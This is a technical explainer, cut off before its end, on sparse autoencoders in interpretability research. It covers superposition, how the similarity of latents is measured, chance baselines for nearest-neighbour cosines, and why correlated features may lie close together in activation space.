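# Neighbouring features in sparse autoencoders and the idea of a single ideal feature dictionary

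## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would an ideal dictionary of features be?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain in human terms how a trained network computes its outputs. Many dictionary entries respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or the word "the" in mathematical prose. Some researchers have hoped that a good enough dictionary would be the one correct list of what the network represents.

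Dictionary entries for related concepts often point in nearly the same direction, and researchers disagree about why. The closeness could come from the network itself or from how the SAE learns, and the answer affects how reasonable it is to hope for a single ideal dictionary.

### Activations, features and superposition

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a fragment of one). We can treat this list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the main stream of activations between layers has 768 dimensions.

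The numbers inside a network are hard to interpret one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property that the network itself represents, such as the text being in French.

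Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in a network small enough to draw. They gave it five features to store in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, as the points of a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions causes interference, meaning that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others. Rare features seldom occur together, though, and a non-linear step can remove small amounts of interference. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

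Underneath this sits the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that an activation vector $x$ is a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. Almost all the $z_i$ are zero on any one input. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its vector would contain directions for tennis, each player, championship matches and events in England, but none for cats or algebraic geometry.

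The hypothesis combines two claims, which *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates. The first is that the activations are such a sum, and the second is that a linear probe, which is a single weighted sum of the activations, can recover each feature. The second claim requires more dimensions. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are present at once, roughly $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions suffice when any decoding method is allowed, whereas linear probes need a number that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. Both cases still allow exponentially many features. The paper also shows that each feature's direction must be nearly at right angles to the probes for other features, but the feature directions themselves may overlap heavily.

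### Encoder, decoder and loss

Nobody has the list of $a_i$ for a real language model, so researchers estimate it, and an SAE is one way of doing so. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it in two steps:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets many of them to zero. The simplest choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The output $f(x)$ has one number per dictionary entry. The decoder multiplies each number by its entry's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, then adds up the results and a constant offset to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

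Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two main parts:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in the dictionary, weighted by $\lambda$. In the original design, $S$ is the sum of the entries' activations (the L1 penalty). An SAE could lower this penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to match, so designers hold each direction at length one. The TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each input and needs no sparsity penalty. Neither design's loss measures whether an entry means anything or what later layers do with the activations.

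Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines a latent as a decoder direction paired with an activation, which the encoder computes for each input. It reserves "feature" for a property of the model that a latent may or may not capture. Older papers, including Bricken and colleagues', call both latents and these properties features, which makes it easy to assume that whatever an SAE learns was already in the network. One reason for caution, given in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), is that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

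### An example by hand

Suppose a network has just two dimensions and two features. "The token is *the*" lies along $(1, 0)$, and "the text is mathematical prose" lies along $(0, 1)$. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, uses this pair of concepts to argue that an SAE may learn a third latent for the combination. With invented numbers, such an SAE could look like this:

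- Latent 1 has decoder direction $(1, 0)$ and computes $x_1 - x_2$.
- Latent 2 has decoder direction $(0, 1)$ and computes $x_2 - 2x_1$.
- Latent 3 has decoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and computes $2x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 7$.

All three pass through a ReLU, the decoder's offset is zero, the penalty is L1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

| Input | $x$ | Before the ReLU | Latent activations | Reconstruction | Loss (error + penalty) |
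|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" outside mathematics | (3, 0) | 3, −6, −1 | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 0 + 0.3 |
| another word in mathematics | (0, 4) | −4, 4, −1 | 0, 4, 0 | (0, 4) | 0 + 0.4 |
| "the" in mathematics | (3, 4) | −1, −2, 5 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 + 0.5 |
| "the" in faintly mathematical text | (3, 2) | 1, −4, 2 | 1, 0, 2 | (2.2, 1.6) | 0.8 + 0.3 |

If latent 3 is removed and the first two latents copy $x_1$ and $x_2$, the input $(3, 4)$ needs activations of 3 and 4. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Latent 3 therefore adds no information about this input, but it lowers the loss by making the description shorter, so the SAE ends up with three latents for a network with two features. In the last row, the two-latent version would have a loss of only 0.5, against 1.1 with latent 3, because the combined latent represents a fixed ratio of the two features.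 Till assumes a roughly fixed ratio at first, and suggests that when the ratio varies, an SAE with spare capacity may learn several combined latents for different ratios.

Researchers report the width, sparsity and reconstruction error of every SAE. Width is the number of latents, which is three in the example. The sparsity level, L0, is the average number of latents active on one input, which is 1.25 over the example's four rows. Leask and colleagues studied eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, so the widest had 128 latents for every dimension of the activations. As width increased, the mean squared error of the reconstruction fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between about 35 and 44.

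Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the example, latents 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0, while latent 3 has a similarity of 0.6 with latent 1 and 0.8 with latent 2. The similarity between two random directions in 768 dimensions typically differs from 0 by about 0.04, so values like 0.6 and 0.8 would be very unlikely to arise by chance in a real model. Two latents of the same SAE are neighbours if their decoder directions have high cosine similarity.

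Whether two latents are neighbours depends only on their decoder directions. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that these directions need not indicate when the latents are active. Two latents can share a direction and never be active on the same input, or lie at right angles and always be active together. In practice, decoder similarity and activation similarity often agree. When Leask and colleagues compared latents across two of their GPT-2 SAEs, decoder similarity accounted for most of the variation in activation similarity (R² = 0.87) among pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

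### What an ideal dictionary would be

Interpretability researchers would want their list of basic units to be unique, complete and atomic, according to Leask and colleagues, who call units that meet all three conditions canonical.

If there is a unique ideal list of features, no other list is equally good. Two SAEs trained identically except for their random starting weights would be evidence against such a list if they fit the activations equally well but learned different latents.

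A complete dictionary has an entry for every feature the network represents. A small dictionary is incomplete if a larger one has a latent for something the small one leaves out entirely, rather than describes more coarsely.

An entry is atomic if it cannot be divided into other entries. Latent 3 in the example above breaks this condition. Leask and colleagues give a larger example, in which a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time ("blue" and "square"). Nine latents, one for each combination, can describe the same shapes with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine, although they are combinations of only six properties.

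The nine-latent dictionary covers every coloured shape, so it is complete for this small world, but it is not atomic. The example also casts doubt on uniqueness. Both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs perfectly, so the choice between them depends on whether we prioritise sparsity, which favours the nine-latent dictionary, or atomicity, which favours the other.

Even if an ideal dictionary exists, SAEs may not find it, because current training methods may distort the network's canonical units. Leask and colleagues test what SAEs find, not whether such units exist, and they state that they do not know whether they do. Peng and colleagues prove that a sufficiently strict version of the linear representation hypothesis implies a single efficient dictionary, so researchers can look for evidence of whether such a dictionary exists.

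The hope for a single ideal dictionary goes back at least to 2023, when Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. In the wider SAEs, several narrower latents replaced a single broad one, an effect called feature splitting. They conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" given unlimited width, and called its members "true features". On this view, a narrower dictionary summarizes the true features at lower resolution, so the exact width would matter less.

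Bricken and colleagues already included neighbouring features in their conjecture. They supposed that true features often come in sets of similar ones, which the model packs tightly together. They also noted that if some features form continuous families, the question of the correct number of features may not be well posed.

### Why closeness is a puzzle

Related latents lie near one another, which the 2022 toy models would not lead us to expect. In those models, features repel each other because overlap causes interference. A dictionary would then be a list of independent concepts, spread out as evenly as the space permits, and "Monday" would be no more likely to lie near "Tuesday" than near "base64".

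Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* turns this into a thought experiment. One person describes an activation space to another by listing 100 million features in plain words, along with when each is present. The listener then builds a copy of the space, giving the features any directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. If the list had explained everything that matters, the copy would be as good as the original, and a two-dimensional map of the original directions would look like noise. In fact, such maps have a lot of structure, and the days of the week lie on a circle in the right order.

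This falls short of refuting the linear representation hypothesis, since Garg and colleagues' result lets feature directions overlap as long as the probes keep them apart. The hypothesis permits neighbours without accounting for them. Four explanations are on offer, and more than one may be true:

- The network itself may place related features together, because interference between features that tend to occur together can help to reconstruct them, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found in small autoencoders that they trained on word occurrences.
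- The SAE's training may produce the closeness, because the sparsity penalty rewards latents for common combinations, and combinations with a shared part ("the" in mathematics, "the" in physics) point in similar directions.
- Neighbouring latents may be pieces of one curved feature, such as a circle of weekdays, which an SAE can only cover with several straight directions.
- Neighbouring latents may belong to one functional module, a part of the network that does a distinct job and interacts only weakly with the rest.

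## Do related latents really lie close together?

All four explanations assume that related latents lie close together. Whether this is true depends on what counts as related and how close unrelated directions would lie anyway.

### Three ways for two latents to be alike

Besides decoder cosine, Suvorikova and colleagues define two other similarities between latents. Activation similarity compares when the latents fire and how strongly. If $h_j(x)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on input $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs, then

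$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j(x)\,h_k(x)]}{r_j\, r_k}, \qquad r_j = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j(x)^2]}$$

Dividing by $r_j$ and $r_k$, the root-mean-square activations of the two latents, corrects for differences in their overall strength. The value is 0 when the latents never fire on the same token and 1 when their activations are always in the same proportion.

Causal similarity compares what the latents do to the model's output. A researcher subtracts latent $j$'s contribution from the activation vector, runs the rest of the model, and records the change in the output, $e_j(x)$. Causal similarity is the cosine between the changes for two latents, taken over all inputs:

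$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2}}$$

It is 1 when removing either latent has the same effect, up to scale, and −1 when the effects are opposite.

These measures give different results even in the two-dimensional example with "the" and mathematical prose. Suppose the four inputs are equally common and the later layers use only the difference $x_1 - x_2$.

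| Pair of latents | Decoder cosine | Activation similarity | Causal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("the") and 2 (mathematics) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 ("the") and 3 ("the" in mathematics) | 0.6 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 2 (mathematics) and 3 ("the" in mathematics) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Latents 2 and 3 have the highest decoder cosine, but they never fire together, because latent 3 fires instead of latent 2 whenever the mathematical word is "the". Latents 1 and 3 fire together only on the faintly mathematical input. There, removing latent 1 lowers $x_1 - x_2$ and removing latent 3 raises it, so they have opposite effects even though their directions are fairly close.

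Suvorikova and colleagues use two small constructions to prove that decoder cosine and activation similarity can vary independently. In the first, every activation vector is some multiple $z$ of a single direction $g$. One latent fires when $z$ is at most 2 and another fires when $z$ is above 2, and both have decoder direction $g$. Together they reconstruct every input perfectly, with a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. In the second, every activation vector is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular. Two latents, one for each direction, both fire with strength $z$. The reconstruction is again perfect, but the decoder cosine is 0 and the activation similarity is 1.

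Sparse training would discourage the pair at right angles, since a single latent pointing between $g_1$ and $g_2$ has a lower penalty. It would put less pressure on the pair that shares a direction, because only one of the two fires on any input. We should therefore expect some neighbours in real SAEs to fire one at a time.

Causal similarity is related to the other two measures by a simple formula if everything after the SAE's layer acts on the activations as a fixed matrix $J$:

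$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\,\times\,\cos(J d_j,\, J d_k)$$

Activation similarity is therefore an upper limit on the size of causal similarity. The other factor is the cosine between the decoder directions after the later layers have transformed them, which may have little to do with their original cosine. A matrix can map two perpendicular directions to the same output, or two nearly parallel directions to opposite outputs. For example, suppose $d_j$ points along $u + 0.1v$ and $d_k$ along $u - 0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Their cosine is 0.98, but if the later layers map $u$ to zero, the two latents push the output in opposite directions.

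The later layers of a language model are not linear, so for real models the formula is an approximation that works best when the removed contributions are small. Under this definition, two latents for "the" in different branches of mathematics could also push the model towards similar next words and still have a causal similarity of zero, because they never fire on the same token.

In practice the measures agree more often than these constructions might suggest, though this depends on how one measures effects. Bricken and colleagues compared latents from two separately trained one-layer models by their activations and by their logit weights, the amounts by which a latent raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. One pair of latents fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were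 negatively correlated. Both latents strongly predict the full stop that follows "pone", and the disagreement came from tiny effects on tokens that were never plausible there. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the effects by which token actually came next, the two kinds of similarity correlated quite highly.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a more serious mismatch, in which an SAE can learn a decoder direction that matches a known feature while the encoder almost never activates that latent for the feature, because other latents usually rank higher in the TopK selection. Across the two SAEs in the audit, a latent's cosine similarity with its target correlated at 0.657 with how specific the effect of removing it was, so cosine similarity accounted for about 43% of the variation in specificity.

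Most evidence about closeness still uses decoder cosine. Leask and colleagues chose it because it takes less compute than activation similarity and captures what a latent adds to the reconstruction. They found that the two measures agree strongly for pairs of latents from *different* SAEs, where each dictionary needs its own latent to represent the same thing. Within one SAE, a second latent with the same direction and activations would be redundant, so the agreement may be weaker among neighbours.

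### What the early maps could and could not show

Bricken and colleagues put decoder directions from SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on one two-dimensional map. They used UMAP, which tries to keep each point near its closest neighbours from the original space. Latents for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) formed a cluster, as did latents for Arabic script. The narrowest SAE had one base64 latent, the middle one had three and the widest had many more. Bricken and colleagues took the map as confirmation that similar features have small angles between them. Because the map combines three dictionaries, though, some points in a cluster may be the same latent learned again at another width, and those points aren't evidence that latents within one SAE are neighbours.

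The best-known neighbourhood comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent in the largest SAE responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The latents around it concern San Francisco and California, according to the LessWrong post *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*.

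The name of this latent describes only its strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues report that it activates more weakly on similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates the latent is not about the bridge. A latent this broad may share much of its content with a latent for San Francisco landmarks. Some neighbouring latents may therefore overlap more than one would expect from their labels.

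Geometry also makes two-dimensional maps weak evidence of closeness. In 2,304 dimensions, up to 2,304 directions can be perpendicular to one another, and therefore equally far apart. At most three points can be equally far apart on a flat page, so the algorithm has to distort most of the distances. UMAP and the similar method t-SNE prioritise keeping each point near its closest neighbours, which makes the size of a cluster and the gap between two clusters hard to interpret.

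These maps also have no fixed scale. A latent may end up right next to its closest neighbour whether their cosine is 0.1 or 0.9. A map can show that the *order* of the cosines carries information about meaning, because the algorithm is not given the labels. If base64 latents end up side by side, they were closer to each other than to most other latents, but the map does not show how close.

Grouping by decoder cosine can also miss some kinds of relatedness. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) sorted 2,048 latents from a GPT-2 Small SAE into ten clusters. They labelled each latent by whether the tokens around its strong activations were mostly letters, digits, symbols or a mixture. Purity, the share of latents that carry the majority label of their cluster, was 0.754 for clusters based on decoder cosine and 0.854 for clusters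 based on simple token counts.

No decoder-cosine cluster had letters as its majority label. Overall purity was the same as purity within the symbol-dominated clusters, which suggests that symbols were the majority in nearly every cluster. In that case, a single cluster containing every latent would have scored about as well. The labels are crude and the test text was only about 79,000 synthetic tokens, so we can conclude little from the result about topics like San Francisco. But it does mean that a cluster on a map is evidence only for the kind of similarity that someone has checked.

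### How close would unrelated directions lie?

To judge whether a cosine is high, we need to compare it with what chance would produce. The simplest baseline is the cosine between directions drawn uniformly at random, which in $d$ dimensions averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 2,304 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.02. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the chance of a random direction reaching any given cosine with a fixed direction falls exponentially with the number of dimensions.

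A nearest neighbour is the best match out of thousands, so its cosine will be well above the typical value even if all the directions are random. For $N$ random directions, the largest cosine with a given direction is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}$$

With 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the formula gives 0.09, and a more exact calculation gives 0.083. Increasing the number of directions to 262,144 would raise the value only to about 0.095. The number of dimensions matters more. With 7,680 directions in 480 dimensions, the value would be about 0.17.

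Uniformly random directions may be too easy a comparison, because a model's activations vary much more along some directions than along others. An SAE has to reconstruct this variation, so its decoder directions will lean towards the same part of the space whether or not their concepts are related. A stricter baseline therefore draws random directions with the same covariance as the activations, meaning the same pattern of variation across dimensions. If the variances along the main axes are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, such directions behave roughly as if the space had only

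$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

dimensions. When all the variances are equal, this is the ordinary number of dimensions.

As an extreme example, suppose all the variation were spread evenly over 100 of the 2,304 dimensions. Random cosines would then have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the nearest of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.38. A latent whose nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.35 would therefore be ordinary by this stricter baseline, even though it would look remarkable by the uniform one.

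The stricter baseline can also hide real structure. If the network stores fifty related features close together, its activations will vary more in that part of the space, and random directions with matching covariance will cluster there too. Latents that are only as close together as these random directions may therefore still be close for a meaningful reason. If they are closer, that is good evidence of closeness beyond what the general shape of the activations explains.

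### Nearest neighbours in trained SAEs

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, looked for signs that SAEs crowd large numbers of latents along a single curved feature. They measured the cosine between each latent's decoder direction and that of its nearest neighbour, using SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The cosines were substantially higher than for uniformly random directions, but few were extremely high.

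In some of the SAEs, though, between 10 and 100 latents had a near-duplicate, meaning a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues found that, in one SAE with about 262,000 latents, every such neighbour was dead, meaning that it never fired in over 250 million tokens of text. Many of the latents paired with these dead neighbours fire on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they wonder whether several latents began to cover some curved feature during training, and one was then turned off when two came too close, because this lowered the sparsity penalty.

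A dead latent still has a decoder direction, so a search for neighbours based only on direction will count it. This could badly distort the results for wide SAEs. Templeton and colleagues classed about 2% of latents as dead in their narrowest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the widest, based on a sample of 10 million tokens. Some of these latents may be very rare rather than dead, since the sample was much smaller than the one Michaud and colleagues used.

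Near-duplicates were far more common in an SAE that Michaud and colleagues trained on Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, than in the Gemma Scope SAEs. It had 7,680 latents and an L1 penalty, and a meaningful fraction of its latents had a neighbour with very high cosine similarity. They warn that these could be plain copies, which L1 does little to prevent. If one latent with an activation of 3 is split into two latents with the same direction and activations of 1 and 2, the reconstruction and the L1 penalty stay the same. The Gemma Scope SAEs penalise the number of active latents, so a second copy would increase their penalty. The difference between the two sets of SAEs may therefore come more from the penalty than from the difference between language and vision, although the experiment changed both at once.

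High cosines do not tell us whether neighbours have related meanings. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested this by checking whether latents with similar directions tend to fire in the same stretches of text. They counted a pair as co-firing if both latents were active somewhere within the same block of 256 tokens. From these counts they computed the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

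$$\phi = \frac{p_{jk} - p_j\, p_k}{\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)\;p_k(1-p_k)}}$$

$p_j$ is the share of blocks in which latent $j$ fires, and $p_{jk}$ is the share in which latents $j$ and $k$ both fire. If the two latents fire independently, $p_{jk}$ equals $p_j\, p_k$ and phi is zero.

Li and colleagues measured each latent's phi coefficient with its closest neighbours by cosine and with a randomly chosen latent. Closer neighbours had higher phi coefficients. This is better evidence than a raw cosine because the random latents come from the same SAE, so any general crowding of its directions affects them too.

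Because each block contains many words, two latents can score highly while firing on different words if both belong to the same subject. For example, the latents for mathematics and for "the" in mathematics would score highly because a page of mathematics contains "the" and many other words. Li and colleagues' result therefore shows that neighbours tend to share a topic or kind of document, but it doesn't show whether they fire on the same tokens.

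The link was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12. Many latents in early layers stand for a single token, and two tokens could be similar in spelling or grammar without often appearing in the same passage.

### Parallelograms and the shape of the whole cloud

If related latents are close, the differences between them might be regular too. In older work on word vectors, the difference between "man" and "woman" was roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms among SAE latents, along with trapezoids, in which the two differences have the same direction but different lengths. They computed the difference between every pair of decoder directions and clustered the results. A relation like "country to capital" should show up as one cluster containing many pairs, but they found mostly noise.

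To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the model's own activations for pairs of words with a known relation. The parallelograms and trapezoids were poor there as well. In layer 0, the differences between paired words varied mainly with word length, which spoils a comparison like Austria to Vienna and Switzerland to Bern because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other words. They then used linear discriminant analysis to keep only the directions that best separate the known relations. The clusters became much tighter, and the parallelograms and trapezoids improved greatly.

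Some of this improvement follows from the method itself, which uses the relation labels to choose which directions to keep. The improvement is also in the model's activations rather than in SAE directions. The paper's abstract describes parallelograms in the "concept universe" of SAEs, but the search among SAE directions found no clear ones. On this evidence, related latents can be neighbours without forming regular patterns of analogy.

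Li and colleagues also measured the shape of the whole cloud of decoder directions. Uniformly random directions would form a round cloud, with nearly equal variance along every axis. In the real SAEs, the variances fell off roughly as a power law over the 100 largest axes. The cloud was most elongated in the middle of the network, with a slope of −0.47 in layer 12, compared with −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24. At a slope of −0.47, the 100th axis has about a ninth of the variance of the largest one, while at the shallower slopes it has about a third.

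An elongated cloud brings directions closer together on average, but at this slope the effect is small. If the layer 12 power law continued over all 2,304 dimensions, the formula for $d_{\text{eff}}$ would give about 1,200, and the nearest of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.11 instead of 0.083. Any much higher cosines would have to come from local groups of latents. Li and colleagues also found that the fall-off is slower for the activations than for the decoder directions, which suggests that the covariance-matched baseline might not be much stricter than the uniform one in this model. This is only a rough guide, because a slope fitted over 100 axes may not reflect one or two that dominate the rest.

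Li and colleagues also tried to measure local grouping directly. They used the distances between neighbouring points to estimate the cloud's entropy, which is lower when points bunch together. They then defined "clustering entropy" as the entropy of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance minus the estimated entropy, so a higher value means more clustering.

The paper describes the cloud as strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers, and links this to reduced clustering entropy there, which the figure caption also reports. But by the paper's own definition, a reduced value means *less* clustering. The claim would make sense if the figure showed the estimated entropy itself instead of the difference. The printed formula for the Gaussian entropy also lacks a factor of one half in front of the sum of the log variances, an error that would affect layers differently if it were in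 the code too. The paper therefore does not establish which layers have the most tightly clustered latents.

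## Why would a network place related features close together?

The 2022 toy models of Elhage and colleagues predict spread-out features largely because of their training data. In the main experiments, each feature was absent with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Features of real text are not independent, since "December" and "Christmas", for example, often appear on the same page. Such correlations may be enough to explain why a network would place related features close together.

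### Why independent features spread out

The toy model compresses a list of feature values $f$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it. If $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the recovered value is

$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the feature's own signal. The sum is the interference from all the other features, and $b_i$ is a learned constant.

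When features are very sparse, most inputs that contain any feature contain only one. Suppose an input contains only feature $j$. The correct value for feature $i$ is then zero, but a positive overlap between $w_i$ and $w_j$ pushes the estimate above zero. A negative overlap causes no error, because the ReLU sets negative estimates to zero. A slightly negative $b_i$ also cancels the effect of small positive overlaps, although it lowers the estimate of feature $i$ when that feature is present.

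Elhage and colleagues compare the resulting arrangement to the Thomson problem of how charges that repel one another settle on a sphere. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, the directions formed small groups such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, with different groups at right angles. They suspect that some of this neatness is specific to the toy model.

Some overlap is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions. For $d$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a minimum of $d(d-m)/m$ for the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions reaches this minimum, which is 7.5. But if the features are independent, equally common and equally important, the loss does not depend on *which* of them overlap, so we could learn nothing about a feature's meaning from its position.

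Elhage and colleagues also tested correlated features. The network put these at right angles if it had room, and as close together as possible if it didn't. With even less room, it merged them into a single direction for their sum. In one experiment, six features formed three pairs, and the two members of a pair were always present or absent together. When the features were very sparse, their directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more frequent, each pair collapsed into one direction. So the 2022 paper already contains neighbours, but as a second-best arrangement for features that the researchers had deliberately correlated.

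### Mendel's challenge

Jake Mendel of Apollo Research proposed the thought experiment about a list of 100 million features to ask what counts as an explanation of an activation space. Sending the listener the SAE's whole decoder matrix would give the position of every direction, but it would explain no more than sending the network's own weights, because nobody understands what the matrix contains. Mendel's strongest evidence that the positions need their own explanation was the circle of weekdays, since high similarity among the seven days would not by itself put them in the right order.

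Mendel considered three possibilities. There may be no general theory, only a separate explanation for each circle or cluster. The theory of superposition may need an addition that explains how feature directions are arranged. Or a different theory may replace it. To make the last possibility plausible, Mendel imagined a space in which the distance between two sentences matches their difference in meaning. Sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and also near sentences about other boats. A clustering algorithm would find both groups, but they would only be a consequence of how the space is organised. An SAE might likewise do well on activations whose basic units are not feature directions.

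Mendel acknowledged a loophole in the argument, which is that the listener might also receive the correlations between features. Mendel was unsure whether a large table of correlations counts as understanding. If the table lists the cosine similarities between directions, it determines the whole arrangement apart from its overall rotation. If it lists only how often features occur together in text, it is an open question whether the arrangement can be derived from it.

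### How overlap can help

Suppose two words each occur in 10% of passages, and both occur in 8%. Each feature has the value 1 if its word is present and 0 otherwise. The average of a feature's square, its second moment, is then 0.1, and the average of the product of the two features, their cross moment, is 0.08. The network has one dimension for both words. With $b_i$ set to zero, it has three simple options:

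- It can store one word and drop the other. This gives a squared error of 1 whenever the dropped word occurs, so the average loss is 0.1.
- It can store the words in opposite directions. A word that occurs alone comes back correctly, but when both occur they cancel and the network recovers neither. That is a squared error of 2 on 8% of passages, or 0.16 on average.
- It can store both along the same direction, each with length $1/\sqrt{2}$. The recovered value for each word is then the average of the two true values. This is exactly right when both words or neither occur. When only one occurs, both estimates are 0.5 and the squared error is 0.5. This happens in 4% of passages, so the average loss is 0.02.

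If the words were independent, they would occur together in only 1% of passages, and the order of the last two options would reverse.

| Arrangement | Loss if the words are independent | Loss if they usually occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one word | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Opposite directions | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Same direction | 0.09 | 0.02 |

In the shared direction, each word's own signal supplies only half of its recovered value. The other half is interference from the other word, which usually occurs with it. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. But the network can no longer tell the two words apart when only one occurs.

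With more features and dimensions, the overlap can be partial. Suppose a few patterns, such as topics, account for all the variation in which words occur, and there are at least as many dimensions as patterns. Prieto and colleagues point out that a linear autoencoder (one without the ReLU) can then recover every word perfectly. If we measure each feature relative to its average, the interference on feature $i$ equals $(1 - \|w_i\|^2) f_i$, which is exactly what is missing from the feature's own contribution, $\|w_i\|^2 f_i$. Real text only approximately meets the first condition, so variation outside the main patterns still causes errors.

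This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Features that rely on the ReLU to remove interference need directions of length about one, so the sum of their squared lengths roughly equals the number of features. With constructive interference, the sum equals the number of dimensions. In the two-word example, the sums are 2 for opposite directions and 1 for a shared direction. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, they would be about 10,000 and 200. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights common in language model training, should therefore favour overlap between related features.

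### Clusters and circles from word counts

Prieto and colleagues tested whether correlations in real text have this effect by training autoencoders on data about which words occur together. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing words like "the". Each of the about 1.6 million training samples recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The autoencoder had the same form as the 2022 toy model. Because the words themselves are the features, the researchers knew the true list of features in advance.

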